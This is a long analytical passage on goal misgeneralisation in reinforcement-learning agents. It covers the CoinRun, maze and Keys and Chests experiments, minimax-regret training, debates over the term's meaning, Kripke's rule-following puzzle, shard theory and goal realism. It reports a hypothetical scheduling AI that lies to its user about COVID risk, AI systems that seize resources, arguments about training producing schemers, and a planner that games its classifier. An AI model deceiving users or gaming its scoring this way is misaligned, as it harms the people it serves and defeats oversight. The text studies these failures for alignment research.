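One is *representational unidentifiability*, in which reward functions assign different numbers but never lead to different behaviour. Doubling every reward does not change which policy is best, and neither does adding the same amount to every state's reward. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also include the case where an agent receives the same reward everywhere. Any behaviour is optimal for such an agent, so no behaviour can rule this case out.

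The other is *experimental unidentifiability*, in which the observed behaviour is optimal for two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps a square $y$ is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through $y$ whenever it lies on a shortest path to $x$. Rearranging the walls distinguishes these explanations. In one new layout, the agent's moves show that $y$ is rewarding. In another, they show that the agent prefers $y$ when $y$ is at most four steps away and $x$ is at least eleven.

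Representational unidentifiability is harmless here, because the dispute over which goal the CoinRun agent pursues doesn't depend on whether the wall is worth 10 points or 20. Experimental unidentifiability does matter, and further experiments can reduce it. Let $K(E,\pi)$ be the set of reward functions for which the policy $\pi$ is optimal in the environment $E$. After observing the agent in several environments, we can rule out every reward function that isn't in all of these sets.

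Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control over how actions lead from one state to another could recover any non-constant reward function, up to a choice of units. The number of experiments needed grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs. For every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that act partly at random but favour better actions. They prove that observing such an agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting future reward,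 reveals its rewards up to a constant.

These proofs assume that the agent is pursuing some reward, which critics of the term deny for the CoinRun network. The proofs still explain the purpose of the experiments on that network. Moving the coin created a second environment, in which "get the coin" no longer fitted the agent's behaviour, if the agent could still detect the coin. Making the end wall permeable created a third. The agent reached that wall 114 times and went through it every time, which counts against "move to the wall".

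The flight-booking assistant was solving an inverse problem with only two of Alice's past bookings as data. If we fix her weight for stops at −5, the bookings are consistent with any weight for cost from about −1.67 upwards, given a suitable weight for night flights. So we can't tell from them whether Alice likes spending money. We could tell from a third booking in which she chose between a cheap and an expensive non-stop flight at the same hour. Alice knew the answer all along, so there was a fact about her preferences even while the data left it open.

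### When the data do distinguish the goals

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of CoinRun agents on sets in which some levels had the coin in a random place. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels in a set of 100,000 greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

Displacing the coin adds two combinations to the earlier count. The agent can reach the coin without the wall or the edge, which scores, or reach the wall and the edge without the coin, which does not. These two results cut the 64 ways of scoring to 16. If we also assume that an extra feature never lowers the score, only "reach the coin" is left. Both the data and the assumption are needed to single out the intended goal.

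However, a single displaced coin could supply both combinations, so this arithmetic cannot explain why the share of such levels matters. It shows which goals fit the data but doesn't predict which policy training will produce. For example, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the upper right-hand corner of a maze and varied the region's size. Once the cheese could lie outside the exact corner, "go to the corner" was no longer a perfect proxy. Yet the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

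An agent can also generalise well when its training data don't guarantee that it will. When Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of CoinRun levels during training, the agent also learned to collect coins in the other 80%, where it had never seen one.

Keys and Chests is harder to explain by missing data. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and the ratio was reversed at test time. Only chests earned a reward, so a reward function that gives a point per key conflicts with the training data whenever the agent picks up a key, and therefore lies outside $\mathcal{R}_{\text{train}}$.

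Keys were scarce in training, so an agent that gathered every key and sometimes visited chests would still do well. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys as a proxy because keys appear more often than rewards.

Monster Gridworld is similar. The agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after they had become useless, but Shah and colleagues point out that training contained the information needed to tell the goals apart. The agent sometimes gained points for eating apples and never for picking up shields. Because monsters were almost always around, however, always preferring shields lowered its score only slightly. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did encounter situations without monsters, and it behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the rate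 of an agent moving at random.

One could object that even these data were compatible with the wrong goal. A reward function could give nothing for a shield while monsters remain and one point for a shield afterwards. This function fits every reward in training if the agent never picked up a shield after the last monster was gone. But it resembles "grue", because it agrees with the ordinary reward function on every observed case and differs exactly where the observations end. Someone who rejects it as contrived can conclude that the training data did show shields to be worthless in themselves.

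The training data fitted both goals equally well in the original CoinRun experiment, but not in Keys and Chests or, on any ordinary view of evidence, in Monster Gridworld. One complaint about the prefix "mis" was that the CoinRun agent had merely continued a pattern in one of the ways the data allowed. That complaint is much weaker when the training rewards contradict the proxy. The agent could still learn the proxy because reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to score well, whether or not the policy correctly represents what produces the reward.

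### How rare the telling situations can be

A proxy can score each step differently from the true goal and still lead to good behaviour, so it makes sense to compare goals by their optimal policies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does this by calling a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level gives no grounds for rejecting a policy that pursues the proxy optimally.

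The opposite kind of level is only "possibly" distinguishing. Suppose a mouse has two equally short routes to a corner, and one passes some cheese that the mouse can eat without ending the run. Some policies that are optimal for reaching the corner get the cheese, and others miss it. Training on this level penalises only the ones that miss it.

The paper's first theorem concerns the share $\alpha$ of training levels that are distinguishing. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.01. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere does perfectly in 99 levels out of 100 and loses at most 1 point in the other, so on average it falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible policy. If training accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best, it can end with this one, even though the data contain levels in which the policy fails.

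The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it doesn't account for which policies a learning method favours. The researchers fill some of this gap by training agents in three kinds of maze and varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. In their version of Keys and Chests, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With levels sampled at random, agents misgeneralised in this maze, and in one where the cheese was usually in the corner, until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In a third maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

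The proposed remedy is minimax-regret training, which tries to minimise a policy's worst-case regret, meaning its largest shortfall from the best possible result, while an adversary looks for the levels where that shortfall is greatest. If the policy ignores the cheese, those are levels with the cheese away from the corner, so the adversary supplies more of them. According to the second theorem, any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result on the true goal, whichever of the available levels it meets later.

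Actual methods only approximate this ideal. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method generalised correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while random sampling needed 10%. The most advanced method did well in all three mazes at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, but it calculated the best achievable score exactly, which is rarely possible in practice. When it had to estimate that score from past runs, it did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests.

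Minimax regret is a good way to find levels that distinguish the intended goal from other goals, but the information about which goal is intended still comes from the reward function. One version succeeded with no distinguishing levels to start from, but it could edit levels, and its edits could create distinguishing ones. The reward function then scored the edited levels, and those scores were new data. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explicitly assumes that such levels are available for training and that the reward is reliable in them.

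### From many goals to an ill-defined term

The training data fit many goals, but this does not show that goal misgeneralisation is badly defined. There may still be a fact about whether the agent has the wrong goal. "The burglar" is well defined even though a muddy footprint may fit the boots of four people, because something other than the footprint determines who broke in.

CoinRun's designers wrote a program that awards points for a coin wherever it lies, and this determines which goal they intended even where the training data do not. The same levels might have produced a different network, but researchers can test the one that training did produce in levels it has never seen. Even if those tests leave several goals that would explain its behaviour, they can still exclude the intended one. The missing premise, that only the training data could determine which goal the designers intended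 or which goal, if any, the agent has, is therefore false for CoinRun.

Underdetermination is also part of what the term "goal misgeneralisation" was meant to describe. An agent that performs perfectly in training can be pursuing the wrong goal only if the training data fit both that goal and the right one. The critic has therefore identified a condition under which goal misgeneralisation happens, which is no reason to think the term is meaningless.

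The premise may be true in other cases. It would be true of the maze with the yellow gem if nothing settled what the designers wanted there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* allows for this by suggesting that future methods might treat the true goal as underspecified in rare, distinguishing levels. Generating more of those levels would not help until someone decided how to score them.

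## Whether "mis" only records what the designer wanted

If designers decide how to score a situation only after training has ended, then calling the agent's behaviour there a mistake may seem to describe the designers and not the agent. The objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The training data permit several generalisations.
2. Nothing in the trained system marks one of them as correct.
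3. Therefore "mis" reports only that the system did not do what its designer wished.

The CoinRun training data do permit several generalisations, and defenders of the term use this fact to explain the failure. It is also mostly true that nothing in a trained system marks one of them as correct. But the claim that "mis" only records what the designer wanted doesn't follow from these points, because the word "only" makes it too strong.

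### The yellow gem and the red line

The objection fits the maze experiment well, in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Langosco and colleagues placed the objects at random in both training and testing, so position could not favour either one. The agent preferred the gem 89% of the time over 102 runs, not counting occasions when it had to pass through the red line to reach it.

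The rewarded object in training was always a yellow line. This leaves open whether a red line would be rewarded and whether a yellow gem would, so there are four ways to score the two new objects.

| Red line scores? | Yellow gem scores? | Goal that fits | Verdict on fetching the gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fetch lines | Goal misgeneralisation |
| No | Yes | Fetch yellow things | Success |
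| Yes | Yes | Fetch anything yellow or line-shaped | Success |
| No | No | Fetch yellow lines only | Depends on the definition |

If only yellow lines earn reward, no policy could earn any in a maze without a yellow line. As with the coin sealed in rock, the trip to the gem is still goal misgeneralisation under the formal definition from Langosco and colleagues, but the agent's regret is zero.

The agent behaves identically in all four rows, so the verdict depends on what somebody wanted. As with "left of", this dependence doesn't make the verdict a matter of taste. A train that arrives at 9:10 is late if it is scheduled for 9:00 and on time if it is scheduled for 9:10. The railway company chose the timetable to suit itself, but "late" doesn't just express the company's disappointment, because anyone with a clock and the timetable can check.

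### One intention, a hundred agents

If "mis" recorded only what the designer wanted, the verdict on whether an agent had misgeneralised could not change unless the designer's wish did. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) provides a good test of this, although its purpose was to investigate why the agent preferred the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents and ran them through more than 10 million episodes.

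They first found a flaw in the original experiment. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking made the line vanish in about half and the gem in about a fifth. An agent that fetches the gem because it can't see the line has not chosen colour over shape. The preference for colour is probably still real. Even if the line had vanished in half of the 102 runs, and the agent had gone to the gem in all of those, it would still have gone to the gem in 78% of the others.

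Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze, five squares by five, with no dead ends and with objects in pure colours that remained visible to the agent. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. On the same 1,000 test levels, most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but several navigated well and had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line while others still preferred the gem, and most remained competent.

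Suppose the designers wanted the agent to head for lines. In a maze with a green line and a yellow gem, an agent that heads for the gem misgeneralises, and one that heads for the line does not. What the designers wanted, the reward and the training procedure are the same for both agents, so the difference must come from the agents. "Mis" therefore records a relation between what the designers wanted and what the agent does, and a change in either can change whether it applies.

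Ramanauskas and Şimşek favour the explanation that the agents learned to find the line through different colour channels. An agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in the red and green grids and none in the blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green one. An agent that relies on the green grid cannot tell a green line from the yellow line used in training, and it cannot detect a pure red line on a black background. With black backgrounds, roughly as many agents preferred a red line as preferred a green one, though many had no strong preference. The agents' preference between red and green lines statistically accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

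Colour channels explain only part of the behaviour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears in only one grid. They expected no goal misgeneralisation, but when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem. The researchers could not explain this. One agent trained on the yellow line preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

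These results make it harder to find a standard of correctness that is independent of the designer. A hundred learners with the same architecture and training procedure generalised in different ways depending on the random seed, so we can't define the correct generalisation as the one a competent learner naturally makes. Any standard would have to come from outside the network.

A verdict also applies only to a particular test. An agent that relies on green would fetch a green line but leave a red one, so designers who wanted lines would approve of its behaviour only in the maze with the green line. If the agent doesn't detect the red line at all, its failure looks more like a perceptual error than a wrong goal.

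### Wrong by whose standard?

In the comments under Soares's *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends the prefix "mis". He uses "generalisation" neutrally, for however an agent acts in new situations after getting rewards in others. Calling that behaviour "misgeneralisation" requires a standard, and he distinguishes three: the agent's own, some objective standard of correct generalisation, and the programmer's. He adopts the programmer's and suspects that Soares had one of the others in mind.

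Judging mistakes by the agent's own standard would make the term almost useless. An agent that wants yellow things and fetches a yellow gem has made no mistake by that standard, yet the term was meant to describe agents like this. Nobody in the exchange proposes an objective standard.

Byrnes first wrote that "mis" means generalising in a way that makes the programmer unhappy. A commenter he calls Joe found "misgeneralization" an unhelpful word for that and suggested "malgeneralization". Byrnes then crossed out his phrase and wrote that the agent generalises wrongly "with respect to the intended software behavior". He compares this to a programmer who expects her code to do X, sees it do Y and tells a friend that it did the wrong thing. She means wrong by her specification, her plan or the idea in her head.

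The correction matters because a programmer's mood is a poor guide to whether her software works. She may be miserable because her budgeting program correctly shows that she can't pay the rent, or delighted by a bug that makes the villains in her game dance. If "mis" meant that the programmer was unhappy, the budgeting program would count as misbehaving and the buggy game would not.

Joe grants that this use of the word isn't entirely wrong, comparing it to "misbehave" rather than "misfire", but thinks it does little for clear communication. Neither Joe nor Byrnes is sure that "malgeneralization" would be better, since people might read it as short for "malicious generalization".

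By this point they disagree about wording, not about whether the term has a definite meaning. Joe's worry is reasonable, because a reader who imagines that the agent strayed from a natural path will look for an error in its reasoning, when it may have learned one of several patterns that fit the training data. But a misleading name can still apply to a definite set of things, as "guinea pig" does even though guinea pigs are not pigs.

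One weakness of the comparison with software bugs is that specifications sometimes leave cases out. The standard for the C programming language, for example, deliberately leaves the result of certain operations undefined, so a compiler that does something bizarre with them has no bug. If the designers' intention likewise leaves out the yellow gem, an agent that fetches it has generalised neither rightly nor wrongly.

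### Scores that exist and scores that don't

How often there is nothing to consult depends partly on where the reward comes from. A program that calculates the reward can often keep doing so in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent in a three-dimensional world that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gains points for each correct visit and loses them for each wrong one. In training, it could learn the order by following an expert bot. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, and scored far worse than a policy that moved at random.

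One could tell that this was a mistake without asking the designers, because the program deducted points as the agent moved and the agent received its past rewards as part of its input. The system itself therefore contained some sign that the behaviour was wrong. A negative number means "bad" only because the designers decided it should, as a critic could point out, but they built that decision into the training process, which made actions that led to negative numbers less likely.

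Reward code can also fail to cover a new case. The training maze contained only a yellow line to reach, so its reward code left the value of a gem or a red line undefined. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek put both objects into their test mazes, they made the episode end when the agent reached either one and assigned the two different rewards. They chose those rewards for the test, so the values do not show what a gem would have been worth in training.

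Human ratings cover far fewer cases, because they don't exist until somebody gives them. If developers train a system on people's ratings of its answers, only the rated answers have scores. For other answers there is at most a prediction of what people would say. A commenter under Soares's post who helped to write the CoinRun paper calls it "generally sketchy to extend the reward function beyond the training distribution". The commenter also points out that a reward function scores states of the training environment, whereas an agent's goal might concern a wider world that it has learned to model. But the commenter knows of no definition without similarly serious flaws.

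CoinRun's code already awards points for a coin in any position, so extending the reward there is not sketchy. The remark applies better to ratings, and it also applies to the maze if "the reward function" means only the scores given in training.

Another commenter under the post concludes that misgeneralisation is ill defined. On this view, a model generalises perfectly if it matches what training would produce with unlimited data and time, and misgeneralises if it falls short. But nobody could supply unlimited data for an objective such as predicting human writing or getting a good response from people, because the number of people and the amount they write are finite.

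This is a good argument against defining misgeneralisation by an unlimited supply of data, but the two definitions from 2022 don't do that. They need a standard for the situation at hand, which can exist without one for every possible situation, just as an examiner can mark this year's essays without knowing how to mark every possible essay.

### Wishes, blueprints and behaviour

"What the designer wanted" can mean the behaviour she hoped for or the objective she wrote down. *Goal Misgeneralization* separates these with a scheme, taken from Ortega and colleagues, that has three kinds of objective:

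- The *ideal objective* describes the good behaviour that the designers have in mind. These are their wishes.
- The *design objective* is what they actually use to build the system, such as a reward function. This is their blueprint.
- The *revealed objective* is whatever best describes what the system does.

A gap between the ideal and design objectives is misspecification, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives is goal misgeneralisation. On this scheme, the "mis" in "goal misgeneralisation" means that the system's behaviour departs from the design objective, so a system that faithfully follows a design its designer comes to regret has not misgeneralised. The ideal and design objectives agree in CoinRun, but where they differ, the choice of which one to compare behaviour with can change the diagnosis.

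A hypothetical example from Shah and colleagues illustrates this. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, developers train an AI system to schedule Alice's social life. She tends to meet her friends in restaurants, so booking restaurants and booking whatever she prefers usually lead to the same result. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. The system may know that she prefers one, but it still urges her to go to a restaurant. It reminds her how much she has missed the curry and tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people can't get COVID. She believes this and agrees to go.

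Shah and colleagues present the example as goal misgeneralisation without specifying a scoring function. Suppose the developers' code gives a point for every booking Alice accepts. She accepted the restaurant, so the system did what the code rewards, and the fault is misspecification. Suppose instead that the code scores each booking against the first preference Alice states. She asked for a video call, so the restaurant scores nothing, and the fault is goal misgeneralisation. Both versions of the code could have given identical scores throughout training.

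We could instead use the ratings that people would have given. Alice would probably have rated the booking highly just after she agreed to it, and badly once a doctor had told her the truth. Someone else who read the conversation and knew about vaccines would have rated it badly straight away. Ratings therefore give a single answer only once we decide who rates the booking, when, and what they know.

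The designers' considered judgement is steadier. If they knew the facts and had time to think, they would surely say that the system should have arranged the call, because they wanted it to serve Alice's preferences, not talk her out of them. They would clearly judge the behaviour a failure, but to tell whether it is misspecification or goal misgeneralisation, we also have to know what the blueprint rewards.

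Even then, the code that counts acceptances is hard to classify. If, during training, Alice accepted only bookings she liked, every point the system got was correct. The scoring function was still wrong, because it would also reward a booking she accepted because of a lie. This is misspecification if a correct specification has to be right in every situation, and goal misgeneralisation if it only has to give the right scores in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* is compatible with both readings. It takes the intended goal from the scoring function, but it also describes the failure as one that occurs "despite receiving correct feedback during training".

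A practical reason to require that the scoring function also be right in the new situation is that this separates two faults that need different repairs. More varied training worked in CoinRun. If the scheduler's code checks Alice's stated preference, training on some pandemic weeks should help, because the system would gain nothing by pushing restaurants. But if the code counts acceptances, training on those weeks could reward the system for lying successfully, so the developers would have to fix the score first. They can tell which fault they have by checking what the existing code would return for the restaurant booking.

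If no such code exists, the designers' considered judgement is the best substitute. People who use different standards may then give the same failure different names, but they can still agree that the system knew Alice wanted a call, booked a restaurant and lied to her about the risk.

### Cases nobody had in mind

The scheduler's developers had presumably never thought about a pandemic. Shah and colleagues list other conditions that stay fixed throughout training, such as cheap clean water in developed countries and the absence of a major world war. If an intention covered only the cases somebody had considered, it would not cover the situations where goal misgeneralisation tends to happen.

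The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more radical worry in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Somebody asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant a different function, *quus*:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

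In that case, you should have answered 5. Your past answers fit both functions equally well. Having a general method in mind, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together, doesn't settle which function you meant, because you have only ever counted small heaps and the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

In Goodman's riddle there is still a fact about the colour of the next emerald, but Kripke's sceptic denies that there is any fact about what you meant. If the sceptic is right, the designers' intention can't settle what the training data leave open. Suppose the designers asked for "the line" and had only ever dealt with yellow lines. The sceptic could say that by "line" they meant *lem*, a word that applies to lines in mazes with a yellow line and to gems in all other mazes. The agent that fetched the gem would then have done what they asked.

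One reply is that you meant plus because you were disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that our dispositions are finite, since nobody lives long enough to add extremely large numbers, and that they include dispositions to make mistakes. On this account, someone who regularly forgets to carry would be calculating some odd function correctly, when in fact they are adding badly. The first objection hardly matters for the maze, because a designer can answer a question about a gem in a few seconds, but the second does, as Alice's acceptance of the restaurant illustrates. We can ask what people would say if they knew the facts and had time to think, but we can't define those conditions as whatever leads them to the right answer, since the right answer is what we are trying to identify.

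Another reply, drawing on David Lewis, is that some candidate meanings are more natural than others, so "plus" is a better candidate than "quus". Naturalness also rules out "lem", but it doesn't favour "line" over "yellow thing", since both are natural. Intentions have an advantage over training data here, because a designer who thinks "fetch the line" is using a word that applies to red lines and not to gems, whereas the training rewards came with no such word.

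John McDowell argues that the sceptic wrongly assumes that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. Someone who has learned to add doesn't have to choose an interpretation of "plus" before answering 125. Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, stops looking for a fact about the individual and appeals to the community. On his account, we say that people mean plus if their answers agree with ours often enough. By that test, the designers meant lines if they used the word as other people do, and other people call a red line a line.

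Philosophers have not settled on any of these replies. But if the sceptic is right, the problem affects every rule and every word, so there would be no fact about whether a cashier gave the wrong change or whether Byrnes's programmer has a bug. Appealing to the reward code does not avoid the problem, because, as Kripke points out, a physical machine can break down, and we can call an output a malfunction only by appealing to what the designer meant the machine to compute. A critic who thinks "misgeneralisation" is worse defined than "bug" or "wrong change" therefore needs a different argument.

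Ordinary gaps in people's intentions cause more trouble. A general intention can cover cases nobody imagined, just as a café's "no dogs" sign covers breeds the owner has never heard of. But the sign may leave open whether robot dogs are allowed. "Schedule meetings where Alice prefers" covers the pandemic, because she has a preference and states it. "Fetch the line" covers a red line. If the designers had only pointed at a yellow line on the screen and thought "fetch that", their intention might not have settled anything about red lines or yellow gems.

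The designers could still decide afterwards what they wanted. They might realise that they had cared about shape all along, because the lines stood for cables that a robot would have to collect. They would then have worked out what their original purpose implied, and the agent that fetched the gem did go wrong. But if they had no such purpose and simply picked lines, they would be setting a new standard, which could apply to the next agent but not to the earlier run.

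## Whether a trained policy has a goal or only heuristics

An agent can have the wrong goal only if it has a goal. Soares's doubts about the term "misgeneralisation" start from this point. He explains them by comparing two AI systems that, during training, both seem to be trying to make people happy.

### Two ways to get happiness wrong

One system pursues a single concept of happiness, which matches ours in ordinary cases but not in the extreme cases that the system can bring about once it is powerful. It ends up pumping people full of opiates. The other system has several desires, for things such as energy and memory, and never pursues happiness itself. In training, these desires happen to balance in a way that produces behaviour that pleases people. Greater capability upsets the balance, and the system then uses most of the universe to get energy, memory and the other things it desires.

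Soares argues in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* that the two systems need different repairs. Designers would have to make the distorted concept of happiness match their own even in extreme cases, whereas they would have to get the system with the mixture of desires to care about one concept in the first place. He worries that people who treat these as the same problem will dismiss both because a smarter AI would surely know what we mean by "happy". He agrees that it would know, and points out that GPT-4 could already explain what is wrong with the opiates, but the difficulty is getting a system to pursue the concept it understands.

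He finds "misgeneralization" misleading for both systems, but more so for the one with a mixture of desires. A child who calls a fox a dog applies the concept "dog" too broadly. The second system isn't applying the concept of happiness too broadly, because happiness plays no part in what it pursues. Similarly, the primates that went on to invent condoms were not optimising for whatever slight concept of genetic fitness they had.

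Langosco and colleagues use the same evolutionary history to illustrate how proxy goals arise. Evolution selects for genetic fitness, but people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. Soares would accept this, but for him, what generalises would have to be a concept inside the primate, not just its behaviour.

Commenters on his post mostly question whether the two systems really differ. One thinks that a single clean goal and "a thousand shards of desire" differ only in degree, because what counts as one goal depends on the concepts we use to describe it. This view has some merit, since wanting food looks like one desire until we divide it into wanting salt, fat and sugar. But several desires can produce new behaviour when circumstances change, even if each desire stays the same. Another commenter compares such desires to the Allies in the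 Second World War, who cooperated until they had beaten the Nazis and then settled into a different arrangement. So the number of desires a system has can matter for predicting its behaviour, even if there is no sharp line between one and many.

The commenter who classed the opiates as misspecification counts the mixture of desires as goal misgeneralisation. Of the two cases, it is the only one this commenter thinks the term fits, and the one Soares thinks it fits worst. Soares also complains that *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* mixes the two problems together, but the paper's definition of a goal explicitly allows a policy to learn several goals that interact in complex ways, like competing human drives.

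Soares gives good reasons not to assume that a policy has a single goal, but the second system he describes has many desires, so he does not show that a policy has none. Denying that the CoinRun agent has any goal requires arguing that it has only heuristics.

### When the usual route is blocked

A heuristic responds only to particular cues, whereas a system with a goal chooses actions by whether they lead to some outcome. The two can look the same in ordinary conditions, so a natural test is to block the system's usual route to the outcome and see whether it finds another.

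Suppose an agent has only the reflex "press right, and jump at gaps", and is in a level where a high wall blocks the way. The only route round the wall begins with a few steps to the left. The agent pushes against the wall until time runs out. An agent with the goal of reaching the right-hand end would go left first, if it were competent enough to find the route.

A route planner on a phone passes the test easily. If a bridge closes, it recommends other roads to the same address, including some it may never have recommended before. But if every bridge is closed, it won't suggest a means of crossing outside its route options, such as a private boat.

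A thermostat is harder to classify. When somebody opens a window, it keeps the room at 20 degrees by leaving the heating on for longer, so it does adjust to a disturbance. But it can adjust only by switching the heating on or off. If the boiler breaks, it keeps sending the same signal, and if somebody holds a hot cup of tea against the sensor, it turns off the heating even in a freezing room.

These cases suggest that having a goal, in this sense, is a matter of degree, depending on how many kinds of obstacle a system can get round that are unlike those in training. In noughts and crosses, a list of rules can deal with every block an opponent could make, because nine squares that each hold a nought, a cross or nothing allow at most 19,683 arrangements. Nobody could write such a list for everything that can go wrong on a journey across a city.

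The CoinRun experiments don't test whether the agent can get around an unfamiliar obstacle. Moving the coin leaves the way to the end wall open, and making the wall permeable removes an obstacle. The agent that learned to go to the upper right-hand corner of a maze provides better evidence. Each maze blocks different routes, yet the agent reached the corner when the cheese was somewhere else. It could have got through any of these mazes by always following the wall on one side, but then it would sooner or later have come across the cheese. Still, it had trained on many mazes, so dead ends were familiar obstacles.

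The two published definitions gave different results for a simpler policy, which moves up an empty room and turns right when it meets a wall. This test classifies that policy as a heuristic because, if we put a cup-shaped wall in its path with the open side facing down, the policy goes in and never comes out.

### Shard theory

The AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner have a theory of why learning might produce many separate drives. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, explains it with an example. Somebody sees a friend smile, which activates the reward centre in their brain. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Repeated rewards build up a *shard*, an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. On this theory, a person's values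 consist of such shards.

Shard theory emphasises the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. On AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety, Pope discussed whether superhuman AI would ruthlessly optimise one coherent goal or be "more like a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, trace the second view partly to *model-free* reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience which actions lead to reward in which situations. The reward adjusts the system's parameters, but this does not make reward something the system is trying to get.

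Shard theory fits the CoinRun agent quite well. The reward for the coin would have strengthened whatever responses came just before it, and most of those involved running right and jumping. Some may have involved the coin, which would explain why the agent missed displaced coins less often than an agent blind to them would have. But a theory that allows any number of shards, each active in any context, could explain almost any result after the fact. Testing it would require predicting which shards a given course of training produces and when they become active.

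A shard can be more than a heuristic. If the café where two friends usually meet has closed, one of them will probably suggest a walk. The friendship shard has then led to a new way to see the friend, so it passes the blocked-route test, although it may be inactive when the same person is doing their taxes. Shard theory therefore supports the view that trained systems have many limited goals at least as much as the view that they have none.

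### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, are more sceptical of goals. They respond to the argument that many more goals would lead an AI to scheme against people than would not, so training is likely to produce a schemer. They think the argument treats training as if it picked a goal at random and the AI's behaviour followed from that goal.

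They call the view behind it *goal realism*. On this view, an AI's goal is more fundamental than its behaviour, as if the AI had a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursued whatever was in the slot. They prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that talk about goals is a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. On their account, the AI learns "a bunch of contextually-activated heuristics", and people may describe these as a goal if that explains the behaviour compactly. Belrose later explained that this was "an argument in the alternative". Their main objection is that the counting argument assumes every possibility is equally likely, and if that objection succeeds, the argument fails whatever goals are.

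One reason they give for doubting goal slots is that a system able to pursue any goal has to retain information that is useless for its current one, and cannot take full advantage of shortcuts. An agent that always has to run right would gain little from this flexibility, so their point is persuasive for CoinRun. It is less persuasive for a system that must carry out many different tasks, because there the flexibility is worth the inefficiency. Engineers have also deliberately built agents that keep the goal separate from the rest of the system. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes an agent called PlaNet, which uses one learned model to predict the results of its actions and another to score them.

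Belrose and Pope argue that even an explicit internal objective may be a poor guide to what a system does. They imagine a hospital planning system that prompts a language model for $N$ plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. The result depends on the language model as well as the classifier. If $N$ is 10, choosing the lowest score can make any given plan at most ten times as likely. A bizarre plan that the language model proposes once in a million attempts would have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being chosen.

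This limit disappears as $N$ grows. Belrose and Pope expect that a planner with a huge number of options would still not scheme to prevent lawsuits. It would find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as having staff constantly clean the operating theatre and never operate. That supports their claim that the planner does not pursue "avoid lawsuits". But such a plan would still deny patients their operations, and a planner that reliably finds the lowest-scoring plan does seem to pursue low scores.

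Belrose and Pope also argue that goal realism leads to absurdity, using the philosopher Jerry Fodor as their example. Fodor asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at little black dots. Where nearly all the black dots are flies, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots eat equally well, so natural selection cannot favour one over the other. Fodor concluded that something was wrong with the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope conclude instead that frogs have no goals that precise. They say evolution and AI training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations those systems are likely to meet.

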